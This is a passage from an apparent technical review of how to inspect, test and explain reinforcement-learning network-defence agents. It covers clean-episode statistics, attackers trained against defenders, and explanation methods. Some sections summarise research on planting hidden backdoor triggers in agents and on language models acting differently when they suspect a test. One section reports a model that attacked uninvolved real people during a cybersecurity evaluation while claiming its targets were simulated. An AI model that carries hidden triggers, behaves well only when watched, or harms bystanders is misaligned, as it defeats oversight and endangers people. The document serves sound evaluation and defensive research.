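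Approval also takes up the operator's time. In the tests by Nyberg and colleagues, the noise-trained agent chose to wait in 94 per cent of its decisions and the more aggressive one in 85 per cent. A two-hour episode has at most 240 decisions, so the first agent could make up to 14 approval requests and the second up to 36. If each request took five minutes to review, the aggressive agent could create three hours of work in a two-hour episode. An overloaded operator might start approving requests without inspecting them.

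### Replaying a live incident

After an incident, investigators can step through the agent's record much as they would an episode on the twin. They may also be able to reconstruct some of the attacker's moves from server logs and disk copies, which would partly restore the attacker's side of the screen.

Replay works only if the organisation saved the agent's exact inputs, the action probabilities, the policy version, and the outcome of every command, in addition to the decision logs that Lohn and colleagues call for. Those logs would also let a reviewer judge whether the agent's actions were lawful and proportionate.

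The time each alert reached the agent also matters. Nyberg and colleagues found that alerts sometimes arrived late. If the log stores only the time of the original event, a replay will show late alerts before the agent received them, and a reasonable decision may look like a mistake.

A sensible first check is to feed the recorded inputs to the saved policy and see whether it produces the recorded probabilities. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the investigators have loaded the wrong version. This check is easy for Nyberg and colleagues' agents because they always give the same action for the same input. An agent that chooses partly at random should reproduce the recorded probabilities, but may choose a different action.

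The investigators can then look for the first point at which something went wrong:

| What the replay shows | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The attack left no trace in the agent's inputs | The sensors |
| The inputs changed but the belief did not | The model behind the belief |
| The belief rose but the probability of acting stayed low | The policy |
| The agent chose a suitable action but nothing changed | The command or the network |

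Testing whether an earlier response would have helped requires staging a similar attack on the twin. The twin should match the network as it was on the day of the incident, so the organisation needs to keep old configurations. Nyberg and colleagues learned the value of keeping them when a technical mishap wiped their entire network and the saved copies lacked some recent changes.

### When to inspect the policy again

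An inspection applies to one policy on one network with a particular pattern of traffic. If any of these changes, the earlier findings may no longer hold.

Retraining is the clearest case, because a new training run can produce a different policy even with the same simulator and reward. The operator can use trace replay to quickly find where the two versions' action probabilities differ most, then run the new version on the twin to see what its choices lead to. The same comparison is needed when a language-model defender's model version or prompt changes.

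A change to the network can affect an agent's performance even if nobody changes the agent. In the CAGE 2 tests described earlier, swapping the names and operating systems of two servers tripled one agent's losses. Lohn and colleagues note that many agents cannot accept an extra machine without retraining, because their neural networks have a fixed number of inputs and actions. Nyberg and colleagues designed their agents to avoid this limit, and removing up to three machines made no significant difference to their scores. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the more direct attacker did not target any of those three machines.

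Drift is harder to notice because it may be gradual. New software, different working hours or an update to the detection rules can all shift the alert counts. In the gateway problem, suppose ordinary traffic changes so that a typical interval is now 1.2 times as likely under an intrusion as under the old normal pattern. No single interval would stand out, but the belief in an intrusion would cross 75 per cent after 21 steps, or about ten minutes, with no intruder present.

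The organisation can check for this by comparing recent counts with those used in training. At one measurement every 30 seconds, a day provides 2,880 intervals. If the share containing a severe alert rose from 2 to 3 per cent, the number of these intervals per day would rise from about 58 to 86, a larger increase than would normally occur by chance if the intervals were independent. Real alerts tend to come in bursts, so a week of data would be safer. This method cannot reveal a change in what attacks look like, because a live network provides few confirmed examples.

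The amount of work that must be repeated depends on the change. A new policy from the same simulator requires repeating steps 5 and 6 of Hammar's procedure. New detection rules require fresh data from step 3, and a new server requires going back to the configuration file in step 1. Collecting 21,000 samples at 30 seconds each takes more than seven days on a single twin, although CSLE can run several copies at once. In the meantime, the organisation could return the agent to advisory mode.

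## What inspection can and cannot establish

If an operator sees an agent shut down the gateway when the belief in an intrusion is 1 per cent, the agent has a fault, however well it performs in other episodes. An episode with no visible fault shows only that the agent behaved acceptably in one situation, against one attacker, with one set of random choices. Fifty such episodes are better evidence than one, but they cannot show that the agent has no faults.

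### How much a run of clean episodes shows

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of all episodes, and an operator inspects n episodes chosen at random. The chance that every one of them is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n episodes without a failure, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table assumes 100 steps per episode and ten seconds to read each step.

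| Clean episodes | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of catching a fault present in 0.1% of episodes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 5% | 14 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 833 hours |

The same formula applies to single decisions, where a low fault rate can still mean frequent faults. The gateway agent makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 0.1 per cent fault rate would produce about three faults a day. However, decisions within an episode depend on one another, so 50 episodes of 100 steps do not count as 5,000 independent tests.

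The bound also holds only if the operator recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the operator notices only half of all faults, the bound doubles, so 50 apparently clean episodes would put the failure rate below 12 per cent.

Retraining can change a policy enough to invalidate a clean inspection record. Rice and colleagues trained the CAGE 4 defender KEEP from scratch three times, using a partly corrected version of its training program. The new policies averaged between −190 and −317 points, compared with −191 for the released one. Inspecting the released policy would have revealed little about the worst of the new ones. The record also applies only to the simulator or digital twin, because the proven limit on modelling error is too loose to extend it to a live network.

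### When the attacker chooses the situation

The 3/n rule requires future episodes to resemble the inspected ones. This is a fair assumption for false alarms caused by ordinary traffic, but an attacker can look for situations where the agent fails and then create them.

A hypothetical agent on the 13-machine CAGE 2 network ignores any intrusion that begins with scans of four particular machines in a particular order. There are 17,160 ways to pick four machines in order. If a scripted attacker scanned at random, there would be an 84 per cent chance that none of 3,000 episodes triggered the failure. An attacker who had discovered the order would use it every time, and the agent would always fail. The operator's bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate would be correct for the scripted attacker but would not apply to this one.

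Real attackers may not need such precise knowledge. Rice and colleagues gave their disruptive attacker the same possible actions as the standard one. They mainly changed how often it chose each action. For example, they raised the chance that it tries to take full control of some machines from 50 to 90 per cent. They also made it return more often to machines it already held. They set these numbers by hand, without searching for weaknesses in either defender, but the disruptive attacker still caused the heavy losses described earlier, about six times those against the standard attacker.

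Most agents have too many possible inputs to test them all. According to Bates and colleagues, the CAGE 2 agent receives 52 bits at each step, four for each machine. That allows 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, different inputs. The 540,000 steps of the official evaluation could cover at most one in eight billion of them. This fraction understates what testing covers, because many of these inputs can never occur and a policy often treats similar inputs alike. A policy can still treat similar inputs differently, which is why formal verification tries to prove statements about all inputs at once.

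Some agents are simple enough that this problem does not arise. If the gateway agent receives only the belief and the number of stops left, an operator can plot its response to every possible belief on one chart.

### Attackers trained against the defender

Changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. An attacker on a computer network usually can't edit the defender's inputs directly, but can influence them, because scans and break-ins set off alerts.

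*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024) tests whether an attacker can learn to mislead a defender through the attacker's actions. Meijer trained a defender in CybORG, froze its policy, and then used RL to train an attacker against it. The attacker could not see inside the defender's neural network. The defender had performed well against CybORG's scripted attackers, but its ability to protect the operational server fell by more than 40 per cent against the trained one. This master's project, carried out in a simulator, shows that such an attacker can exist but not how common the weakness is.

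A larger attempt followed in 2026. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained a language model to write attack strategies:

1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack, keeping every successful break-in and a sample of the failures.
2. A planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and writes a strategy.
3. Another language model turns the strategy into a Python program, with up to three attempts to repair errors.
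4. The program attacks a trained defender in the simulator, and the result becomes the planner's reward.

Only the planner learns. It writes several strategies for each summary, and training makes those that did better than the group's average more likely. The attack programs are not allowed to look up hidden facts, such as which machines are decoys, but the planner learned to avoid decoys by observing how machines behaved.

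The trained attacker worsened the performance of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628 per cent compared with the standard scripted attacker. In another simulator, CyberWheel, it reduced the defender's reward by more than 99 per cent.

If the 628 per cent refers to the increase in points lost, the average loss became about seven times as large. The hand-written attacker in the CAGE 4 audit, which used no learning, made losses six times as large. Much of the damage may therefore come from the attacker's focus on disruption, which would hurt many defenders, and less from blind spots in particular policies. Running the same attack against several defenders would help to separate these two causes. Either way, results against the standard attacker were a poor guide to how much damage a stronger one could do.

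*Trident* attributes the problem to researchers testing defenders almost exclusively on attackers that never adapt. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), which tests H-MARL Expert, likewise argues that a sound evaluation needs automated attackers as capable as the defences.

A strategy debugger can help explain such attacks, but it doesn't generate them. An operator who steps through a successful attack can see whether it set off no alerts, set off misleading alerts, or raised the belief without triggering a response. A search that finds no successful attack is weaker evidence, because an attacker with more training might still find one.

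### Hidden triggers

The defenders above learned their weaknesses by accident, but someone with access to the training process could also plant one deliberately. The agent would behave normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appeared in its input, and would then take an action the attacker chose. In the gateway problem, a rare combination of alert counts might make the agent continue no matter how strong the other evidence was.

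*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) describes a way to plant triggers that is hard to notice in the training data. Earlier methods gave the agent very large rewards for taking the target action when it saw the trigger. In one Atari game where rewards are normally between 0 and 1, these methods produced rewards from −5 to +6, which a simple range check would catch.

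Such bribes are too weak to work if the false rewards stay within the normal range. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 point at every later step or end the episode with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing is worth 99 points, so an attacker who can add at most 1 point for ending the episode cannot make ending it the better choice.

The new method changes the agent's record of what it did. After an episode, the attacker picks a step at which a good action led to a high reward, inserts the trigger into the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from this record that the target action works very well whenever the trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, driving, navigation and simulated network defence. In several of these environments, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time,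 with little effect on normal performance.

An operator who steps through ordinary episodes will almost certainly miss a rare trigger. The training records are a better place to look. The substituted actions never took place in the simulator, so comparing the records with the simulator's log would reveal the mismatch, provided the attacker could not alter both.

A theoretical result suggests that testing can fail to find a trigger even when the tester is looking for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes how a dishonest trainer can build a digital signature check into a model, so that the model's output changes if the input contains a valid signature. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Without the key, a tester who can only feed inputs to the model has practically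 no chance of finding one that triggers the change.

The proof holds if the signatures are secure and the tester has limited computing power. A tester who could examine the model's internals might find the check. The paper also gives a construction that stays hidden from someone who can see every number in the model, but it covers only certain simple networks and training methods and depends on further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. The results concern models that classify single inputs, so they don't transfer directly to agents that act over many steps.

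They also depend on the input having room for a signature, which usually takes hundreds of bits, and the 52 bits of a CAGE 2 observation are too few. A computer testing a billion inputs per second could try every possible observation in 52 days, although it would still need a rule for recognising a triggered response. An agent that remembers earlier observations has more room, and a language model that reads logs has plenty, since an attacker could hide a signature in a file name or a web request. The gateway's three-number threshold policy has no room for a trigger, but someone could still tamper with the program that calculates the belief.

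### Language models that suspect a test

An agent that receives only three alert counts cannot assess whether the network is real. A defender built on a language model might detect that the employees on a digital twin never write to one another, or that the software is years out of date. If the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its good behaviour on the twin will make it look safer than it is.

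The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

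A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in the text that a debugger displays. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words from awareness visible only in its internal workings. The post criticises the AI company Anthropic for measuring how often its newest model treats a situation as a test without estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour.

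Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if they were on their best behaviour. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted the results in opposite directions.

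peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a clearer effect in a small experiment described as very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after a line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line also hints at the purpose of the test, so the result may be compatible with OpenAI's. Neither study tested network defenders.

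Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought nothing was at stake. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a defence agent wipes a healthy server on the twin, the operator should therefore not dismiss the action because the agent had called the twin fake.

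### Deciding what counts as a fault

An inspector can only report a fault after deciding what the agent should have done. Huo and colleagues call this the test oracle problem. Testers of ordinary software can often specify the correct output in advance, but an agent may have several acceptable responses to the same situation, so a test has to allow for all of them and still catch real failures.

A false alarm does not always mean the agent is faulty. If the agent's belief that an intruder is present is accurate, about a quarter of its interventions at a belief of 75 per cent will happen when there is no intruder, even though intervening was reasonable. An operator cannot check the belief's accuracy from a single episode, but could collect 200 unrelated moments when the belief was near 75 per cent. About 150 of them should fall during an intrusion. If only 110 did, the belief would be too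 high.

In the CAGE 4 audit, the success rate for the same restores depended on the standard used to judge them. Rice and colleagues checked both whether the machine was really compromised and whether the defender's observations contained evidence of it. By KEEP's own standard, 46 per cent of its restores were correct, compared with 65 per cent for a simple hand-written rule. The rule also recovered more machines than KEEP, but it scored 333 points worse, almost entirely because of penalties for restores, including orders sent to busy agents. When the rule waited until agents were free, the test no longer showed which defender scored better.

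An inspector should choose the standard for judging the agent's decisions before opening the episode, because knowing the outcome makes it easy to excuse a bad decision that happened to work or condemn a sensible one that didn't.

Huo and colleagues suggest checking relations that ought to hold between runs, which can reveal suspicious behaviour even when nobody knows the best action in either run. The earlier check on the gateway agent does this by comparing the agent's responses at different beliefs. Similarly, swapping the names of two identical servers should not change how well an agent protects them.

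### Measuring what the tests have covered

Programmers commonly measure what percentage of a program's lines their tests have run. This measure is meaningless for a neural network policy. The program runs essentially the same lines at every decision, so a single time step could achieve 100 per cent coverage.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of how thoroughly tests cover the behaviour of agents built on language models. Developers rely on their own judgement, for instance by testing unusual cases, sampling trajectories or setting an acceptable failure rate. Huo and colleagues propose measuring which sequences of tool calls, memory states and effects on the environment the tests have exercised. Because agents behave partly at random, exercising each of these once may not be enough.

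An operator could test a defender on a grid of five attack methods, four entry points and three levels of background traffic, which makes 60 combinations. One clean episode of each would prove very little, because at 95 per cent confidence a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. Showing at the same confidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent in a given combination takes 59 clean episodes, or 3,540 for the whole grid. The grid also omits any attack that its designer didn't think of.

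Equipment failures are also worth testing. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of tests dealt with matters such as security, performance and recovery from partial failures. A tester could cut the alert feed, delay a command or make a firewall report success when it has changed nothing. Such tests might have exposed several of the faults that Nyberg and colleagues found during their experiments.

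### Finding the episodes worth reading

A program can help choose which episodes to read by sorting them by loss, as described earlier, or by looking for other signs of trouble. It need not be very accurate to be useful. Suppose ten episodes out of 10,000 contain a fault. If the program picks out 50 episodes that include only five of those ten, a person who reads all 50 will see the fault five times, whereas 50 random episodes would probably contain none.

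*Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) describes ARLIN, a toolkit from the US research organisation MITRE that is meant to direct attention in this way. ARLIN runs a trained agent and records what happens at every step, including data from inside the agent's neural network. It groups similar steps and, for each group, averages the probability of the agent's preferred action, the future reward the agent predicts, and the reward it receives. It also maps how the agent moves between groups, so that a user can trace the route to a failure.

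Tapley and colleagues demonstrated ARLIN on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. In one group of final steps, both the predicted and actual rewards were low, and the images showed the craft crashing as it landed. In another, the agent predicted a high reward but received a low one. The researchers call this an unexpected failure, and it is probably the more useful kind to inspect because the agent's prediction gave no warning of it.

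For a network defender, a similar group might contain attacks that cause heavy losses without raising many alerts. Low confidence is a less reliable signal. Tapley and colleagues note that it can come from too little training or a difficult situation, but also from a choice that makes no difference, such as which of two equally good decoys to plant.

The paper reports no test on a network defender and no comparison of users with and without the toolkit. ARLIN can group only what the agent encountered during the recorded runs, so if a hidden trigger never appeared in them, no group will contain it.

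Attack generators can fill part of this gap by creating situations that a standard attacker rarely produces. Trident's strategies and programs are readable, so an operator can study the attacker's plan alongside the defender's response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a comparable approach for language models that combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

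An operator cannot estimate how often a fault occurs from episodes selected because they looked suspicious. Even if 50 such episodes are all harmless, the 3/n rule does not apply, because they were not drawn at random. The operator needs a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a directed search to find faults. A program can check the random sample against any rule that can be written down, such as "never shut the gateway when the belief is below 10 per cent". After 10,000 episodes without a violation, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03 per cent, and the operator could use the reading time for problems that no rule covers.

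### Turning a fault into a repeatable test

A fault that an operator finds by stepping through an episode is easily forgotten after the next round of training. Huo and colleagues observe that the checks developers make while debugging agents rarely become automated tests, partly because developers view trajectories and run tests in separate tools.

The false alarm in Hammar and Stadler's demonstration would be easy to turn into a regression test. The test could run 1,000 simulations of 200 quiet steps each and fail if the agent intervened in more than an agreed share of them. Every new version of the policy would have to pass before it reached the digital twin.

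A test can repeat an episode exactly only if it controls the agent's random choices as well as the simulator's. When Rice and colleagues ran two episodes of KEEP with the original evaluation script, the average score was −154. After they fixed the agent's choices too, the average was −194, and a second machine gave the same result. Exact repetition is useful for investigating a failure, but a pass on one fixed set of random choices could be luck, so the test should also run with many others.

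Developers should keep some test cases out of training. An agent that trains on the same 200 quiet steps may learn to handle that sequence without becoming better at quiet periods in general. Developers should also test retrained defenders against new versions of attacks. If a retrained defender survives the attack program that beat its predecessor, the old weakness may be gone, or the attacker may be able to win again after retraining.

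## Comparison with methods that explain decisions

A debugger shows what an agent received and did at each step, but the operator still has to work out why the agent acted as it did. Explanation methods are meant to give the reason. The following example, a false alarm on the gateway network with invented figures, shows what each method adds.

A backup program keeps retrying an expired password. In one 30-second interval, the defender agent receives nine warnings and four login attempts, compared with one warning and no login attempts in a typical quiet interval. The policy is a neural network that takes these counts directly as input, and its probability of stopping jumps from 2 to 90 per cent. The agent blocks traffic, although there is no attack.

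An operator who steps through the episode sees the counts and the probability jump at the same time. The attacker's half of the screen shows no activity, and the server logs trace the burst to the backup program. The operator still doesn't know which count affected the policy's output, or how many other harmless bursts would trigger the same response.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a decision. One common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method replaces some of the inputs with ordinary values, runs the policy again and records the change in its output. The false alarm has two unusual inputs, so this takes four runs:

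| Warnings | Login attempts | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 0 (ordinary) | 2% |
| 9 | 0 (ordinary) | 10% |
| 1 (ordinary) | 4 | 30% |
| 9 | 4 | 90% |

Raising the warnings to nine adds 8 percentage points if the login attempts are ordinary and 60 points if they are already high. The Shapley value of the warnings is the average of these two increases, 34 points. For the login attempts, the increases are 28 and 80 points, so their Shapley value is 54 points. The two values sum to 88 points, which equals the rise from 2 to 90 per cent.

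With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the policy's output when only the inputs in S keep their real values, and the fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could be added. An exact calculation needs one run for each possible group of inputs, which means eight runs for three inputs but about 4.5 quadrillion for the 52 bits of a CAGE 2 observation. Programs such as SHAP, a widely used attribution tool, therefore estimate the values from a sample.

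An operator could produce the same four probabilities in any debugger that allows edits to the inputs. Attribution automates this and reduces the result to one number per input. However, an operator can see from the table, but not from the values 34 and 54, that neither signal alone would have pushed the probability above one half.

The scores also depend on which values are treated as normal. If nine warnings were normal for a Monday morning, the warnings would score zero and the login attempts 80, although the agent's decision would be the same. The scores describe the policy rather than the network. A real password-guessing attack with the same counts would produce identical scores, so attribution cannot distinguish a false alarm from a correct alarm.

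Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, applied attribution to defenders for CAGE 2. Their system had a specialist agent for each of the two active attackers, B-line and Meander, and a controller that chose which specialist to use. They first ran an ablation study, which removes one kind of information at a time and measures the effect on the agent's score. The specialist for Meander normally averaged about −18 points. It averaged −45 without information about which machines had been scanned, and −781 without information about the attacker's access to each machine. SHAP attribution ranked the inputs in the same order of importance.

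Foley and colleagues conclude that the agents are aware that they need to remove attackers. The results support the weaker claim that the policy depends heavily on the access information. Unless the policy was retrained without the removed inputs, part of the drop may also come from giving it inputs unlike those in its training. The ranking is still useful before deployment because it shows the operator that the agent relies most on a "magic" observation, which a live network could not reliably supply.

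The same researchers got a more practical result from recording the attackers' actions. They noticed that Meander scans two different machines within its first four moves and B-line does not. A controller that used this rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. An earlier learned controller, which also decided after four steps, was right 77 per cent of the time for B-line and never for Meander. The rule would be of little use against an unfamiliar attacker, but finding it took only a careful look at the record. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach to two CAGE 2 entries, simplifying the states and actions and tracking important events within an episode.

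### Signals from training

Attribution methods analyse a finished policy. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks numbers that the learning algorithm produces during training. Its agents attack simulated networks, but many of the same numbers are available when training a defender.

One is the temporal-difference error, which measures how far a step departed from the agent's forecast:

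δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the forecast of total future reward after action a in state s, and r is the reward for the step. The middle term is the discounted forecast for the best action in the next state. If the original forecast was 40 points and the reward plus the discounted forecast comes to 55, the error is 15. Large errors late in training mean the forecasts have not settled.

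Another is policy entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions. With two actions, the entropy is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.08 bits when the probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent.

Goel and colleagues trained an attacker for 50 episodes on a simulated network of 500 machines. Its entropy stayed high for 18 episodes, then fell almost to zero between episodes 19 and 25 while the reward was still improving. The reward collapsed only afterwards, so a developer who watched only the reward would have noticed the problem later. From episode 28 onwards, the attacker's preferred action was always to connect to a Git server, which stores source code.

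The signals also helped to explain why prioritised experience replay lowered the reward on networks of 100 and 500 machines. This technique is meant to speed up learning by training the agent more often on steps with large errors. But the error curves stayed high, which suggested that the agent kept replaying surprising steps that taught it little.

The gateway's near-optimal threshold policy has low entropy at almost every belief, so low entropy is not in itself a fault. Goel and colleagues say the entropy collapse caused the later failure, but the order of events is not enough to establish that. A stronger test would keep the entropy high artificially and check whether the reward still collapsed. Goel and colleagues also rate their framework's diagnostic value as high and SHAP's as low. These ratings are their own judgement, and they have not yet tested the framework with practitioners.

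Training signals cannot explain why the gateway agent reacted to the backup program at that step. They could show that the policy had become nearly deterministic before training had included many harmless bursts of logins. In that case, adding more variety early in training would be a sensible fix. An organisation that buys a finished agent may never receive the training records.

### Explanations built into training

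*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) makes explanations part of what the agent learns. The defender receives a provenance graph, a record of which programs started which others, which files they used and which connections they made. One neural network condenses the graph into a list of numbers, and another estimates how far the attack has progressed. The policy uses a running summary of both to choose its response. Phan and Bauschert call this summary a belief state, but unlike the belief in the gateway problem, it is not a single probability that an operator can read.

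The explanation has three parts. It highlights the section of the graph that best supports the estimated stage of the attack, the earlier moments that influenced this estimate most, and the parts of the summary to which the chosen action is most sensitive. Training then maximises:

J = J_RL − λ₁ ‖φ_policy − φ_XAI‖² + λ₂ · Conf

J_RL is the usual RL objective. The term φ_policy gives each feature's share of influence on the action, and φ_XAI gives its share of the highlighted evidence. If two features have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in the policy but 0.5 each in the evidence, the squared difference is 0.18. Phan and Bauschert set λ₁ to 0.1, so the penalty would be 0.018. Conf is a confidence score for the explanation, and it is higher when the evidence is complete, concentrated in a few moments and consistent with the policy.

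They tested the system against scripted attacks on an enterprise test network, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with those of their earlier defender, DeepStage. DeepStage has the same main components but adds explanations only after training.

| | DeepStage | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Confidence score of explanations | 0.71 | 0.86 |
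| Fidelity of explanations | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The first row means that about a third fewer attacks got through. This measure does not count healthy machines that the agent disrupted, so an agent with many false alarms could still score well.

The rise in the confidence score is weak evidence of better explanations, because training directly rewards that score. When Phan and Bauschert removed the reward, the confidence score fell to 0.74, but the F1 score (the main measure of defence quality, which penalises both missed and false detections) fell only from 0.915 to 0.910. Fidelity is more informative because it is not part of the training objective. It measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highlighted evidence is removed.

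An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is bad. If the policy relies on the backup program's logins and the explanation highlights them, the explanation is faithful, but the agent still blocks the customers. The graph would at least trace the login attempts to the backup program, which could save the operator a search through the logs. This advantage comes mainly from the richer input, because the gateway agent receives only three counts and there would be no graph to highlight.

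### Readable substitutes

Some researchers copy a neural network policy into a form that people can read, usually a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In the false alarm, the tree might lead to "stop" when there are more than three login attempts and more than seven warnings. An operator can search ordinary traffic for other intervals that meet both conditions. If there are 40 a week, the problem extends well beyond one backup program.

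*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) builds its tree with DAgger, an established method for learning by imitation:

1. Run the original policy and record its observations and actions.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree choose the actions, and ask the original policy what it would have done in each situation that arises.
4. Add the answers to the records and repeat steps 2 and 3.

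The third step deals with mistakes that build on one another. One wrong action by the tree can lead to a situation the original policy would never have reached. A tree trained only on the original policy's episodes would have no examples of what to do there.

Measuring how often a copy agrees with the original agent is more useful at the steps where either of them intervenes. Agreement over all steps can be misleading. A tree that always waited would agree 94 per cent of the time with the noise-trained agent that Nyberg and colleagues tested, but would not show when that agent acts. For the false alarm, the operator should first give the tree the same counts that the agent received. If the tree doesn't stop, its rules do not explain why the agent did.

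Nyberg and colleagues tried to reproduce one of their agents as a decision tree. The agent recognises machines by their type and connections, but the tree's inputs referred to particular machines, so the tree could not fully represent the agent's policy. They suggest that another kind of rule-learning program might do better, but did not test one.

Researchers can also build a readable structure into the agent from the start. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) organises a defender as a behaviour tree, a flow chart of checks and actions. Separate parts of the tree assess the attacker's strategy and switch the defence, and a display shows users when the agent changes strategy or plants a decoy. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) adds a component that predicts the attacker's next action.

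A behaviour tree needs no copying, so the chart is an accurate record of which component ran. But some components are themselves learned. If the component that decided to block traffic were a neural network, an operator investigating the false alarm would know which component made the decision but not why.

### Explanations written by a language model

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* then uses a language model to turn the tree's decisions into prose. For the false alarm, the explanation might be that the agent stopped because login attempts and warnings were both unusually high. A manager who doesn't read decision trees could understand this.

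The tree may misrepresent the policy, and the language model may misdescribe the tree. If the tree is right in 95 per cent of cases and the language model's description in 90 per cent, and the errors are independent, both are right about 86 per cent of the time. The language model may also add a reason that is in neither the tree nor the data. "Someone was guessing passwords" sounds more satisfying than a pair of thresholds, but the agent's inputs contain nothing about anyone's intentions. Tholl and colleagues, who built CybORGView, call explanations from language models inferential.

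An operator can test such a sentence by changing the input, just as they can test the reasons a language-model defender states. Removing the login attempts lowers the probability of stopping from 90 to 10 per cent, so the sentence would be right about the logins. To check the claim about password guessing, the operator would need the server logs.

### Trials in the British defence programme

*Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) summarises trials of several explanation methods in a research programme led by Dstl. It is a conference poster and gives few measurements, but it covers practical problems that papers about a single method tend to leave out.

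One team recorded the activity of individual neurons in a defender's neural network. They could then identify which neurons mattered for which actions and work out how the agent represented the state of the computer network. The later neurons discard information the policy treats as unimportant, which made this harder. In the false alarm, an operator could compare the neurons' activity with recordings from real attacks. A close match would suggest that the policy doesn't distinguish the backup program from an intruder, but it would not show which input to change.

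Another team combined replay of the scenario with Shapley values and reward decomposition, which splits the agent's forecast of future reward into its sources. For the false alarm, the agent might forecast that leaving the network alone would earn 30 points for keeping the service up and lose 45 to an intrusion. The operator could then see that the block resulted from an exaggerated forecast of intrusion losses, not from ignoring the value of the service. The team found these methods useful for debugging during development, but users also needed to see the context of a decision and possible remedies.

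The same team concluded that step-by-step explanations and explanations after an incident need different designs. Revell does not give the reasons, but some are easy to guess. During an incident, an operator may have only seconds and does not know whether the attack is real, so the live screen for the false alarm might show only the two unusual counts and the server they came from. An investigator the next day already knows about the backup program and has time to compare dozens of similar intervals.

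The trials also showed how users can confuse the quality of an explanation with the quality of the agent. When the agent blocks harmless traffic, for example, users may give a clear explanation a low rating because the decision was bad.

A third team built a model that was meant to be readable from the start, a Logic Tensor Network, which combines a neural network with logical rules. Users could query individual cases through an interface. However, the model was poor at identifying malicious insiders, partly because their behaviour overlapped with that of other employees. This was one model on one difficult task, so it does not show that readable models generally perform worse.

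Explanations can create a security risk. Another study examined inversion attacks, in which someone uses a model's explanations to reconstruct its training data. If the model defends a network, that data could include records of the organisation's traffic. The best combination of protections increased the attacker's reconstruction error by about 33 per cent on average. This result is provisional, and an attacker could still learn something despite the larger error.

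The false alarm shows a simpler way for explanations to leak information. An intruder who saw the rule about three login attempts and seven warnings would know how to stay below its thresholds. Explanations therefore need the same access controls as other sensitive security records.

By February 2025, the programme was entering its final year. Frazer-Nash, the company that leads the programme's development of defence concepts, reported in its *ARCD newsletter* (2025) that several of these concepts were ready to support human defenders.

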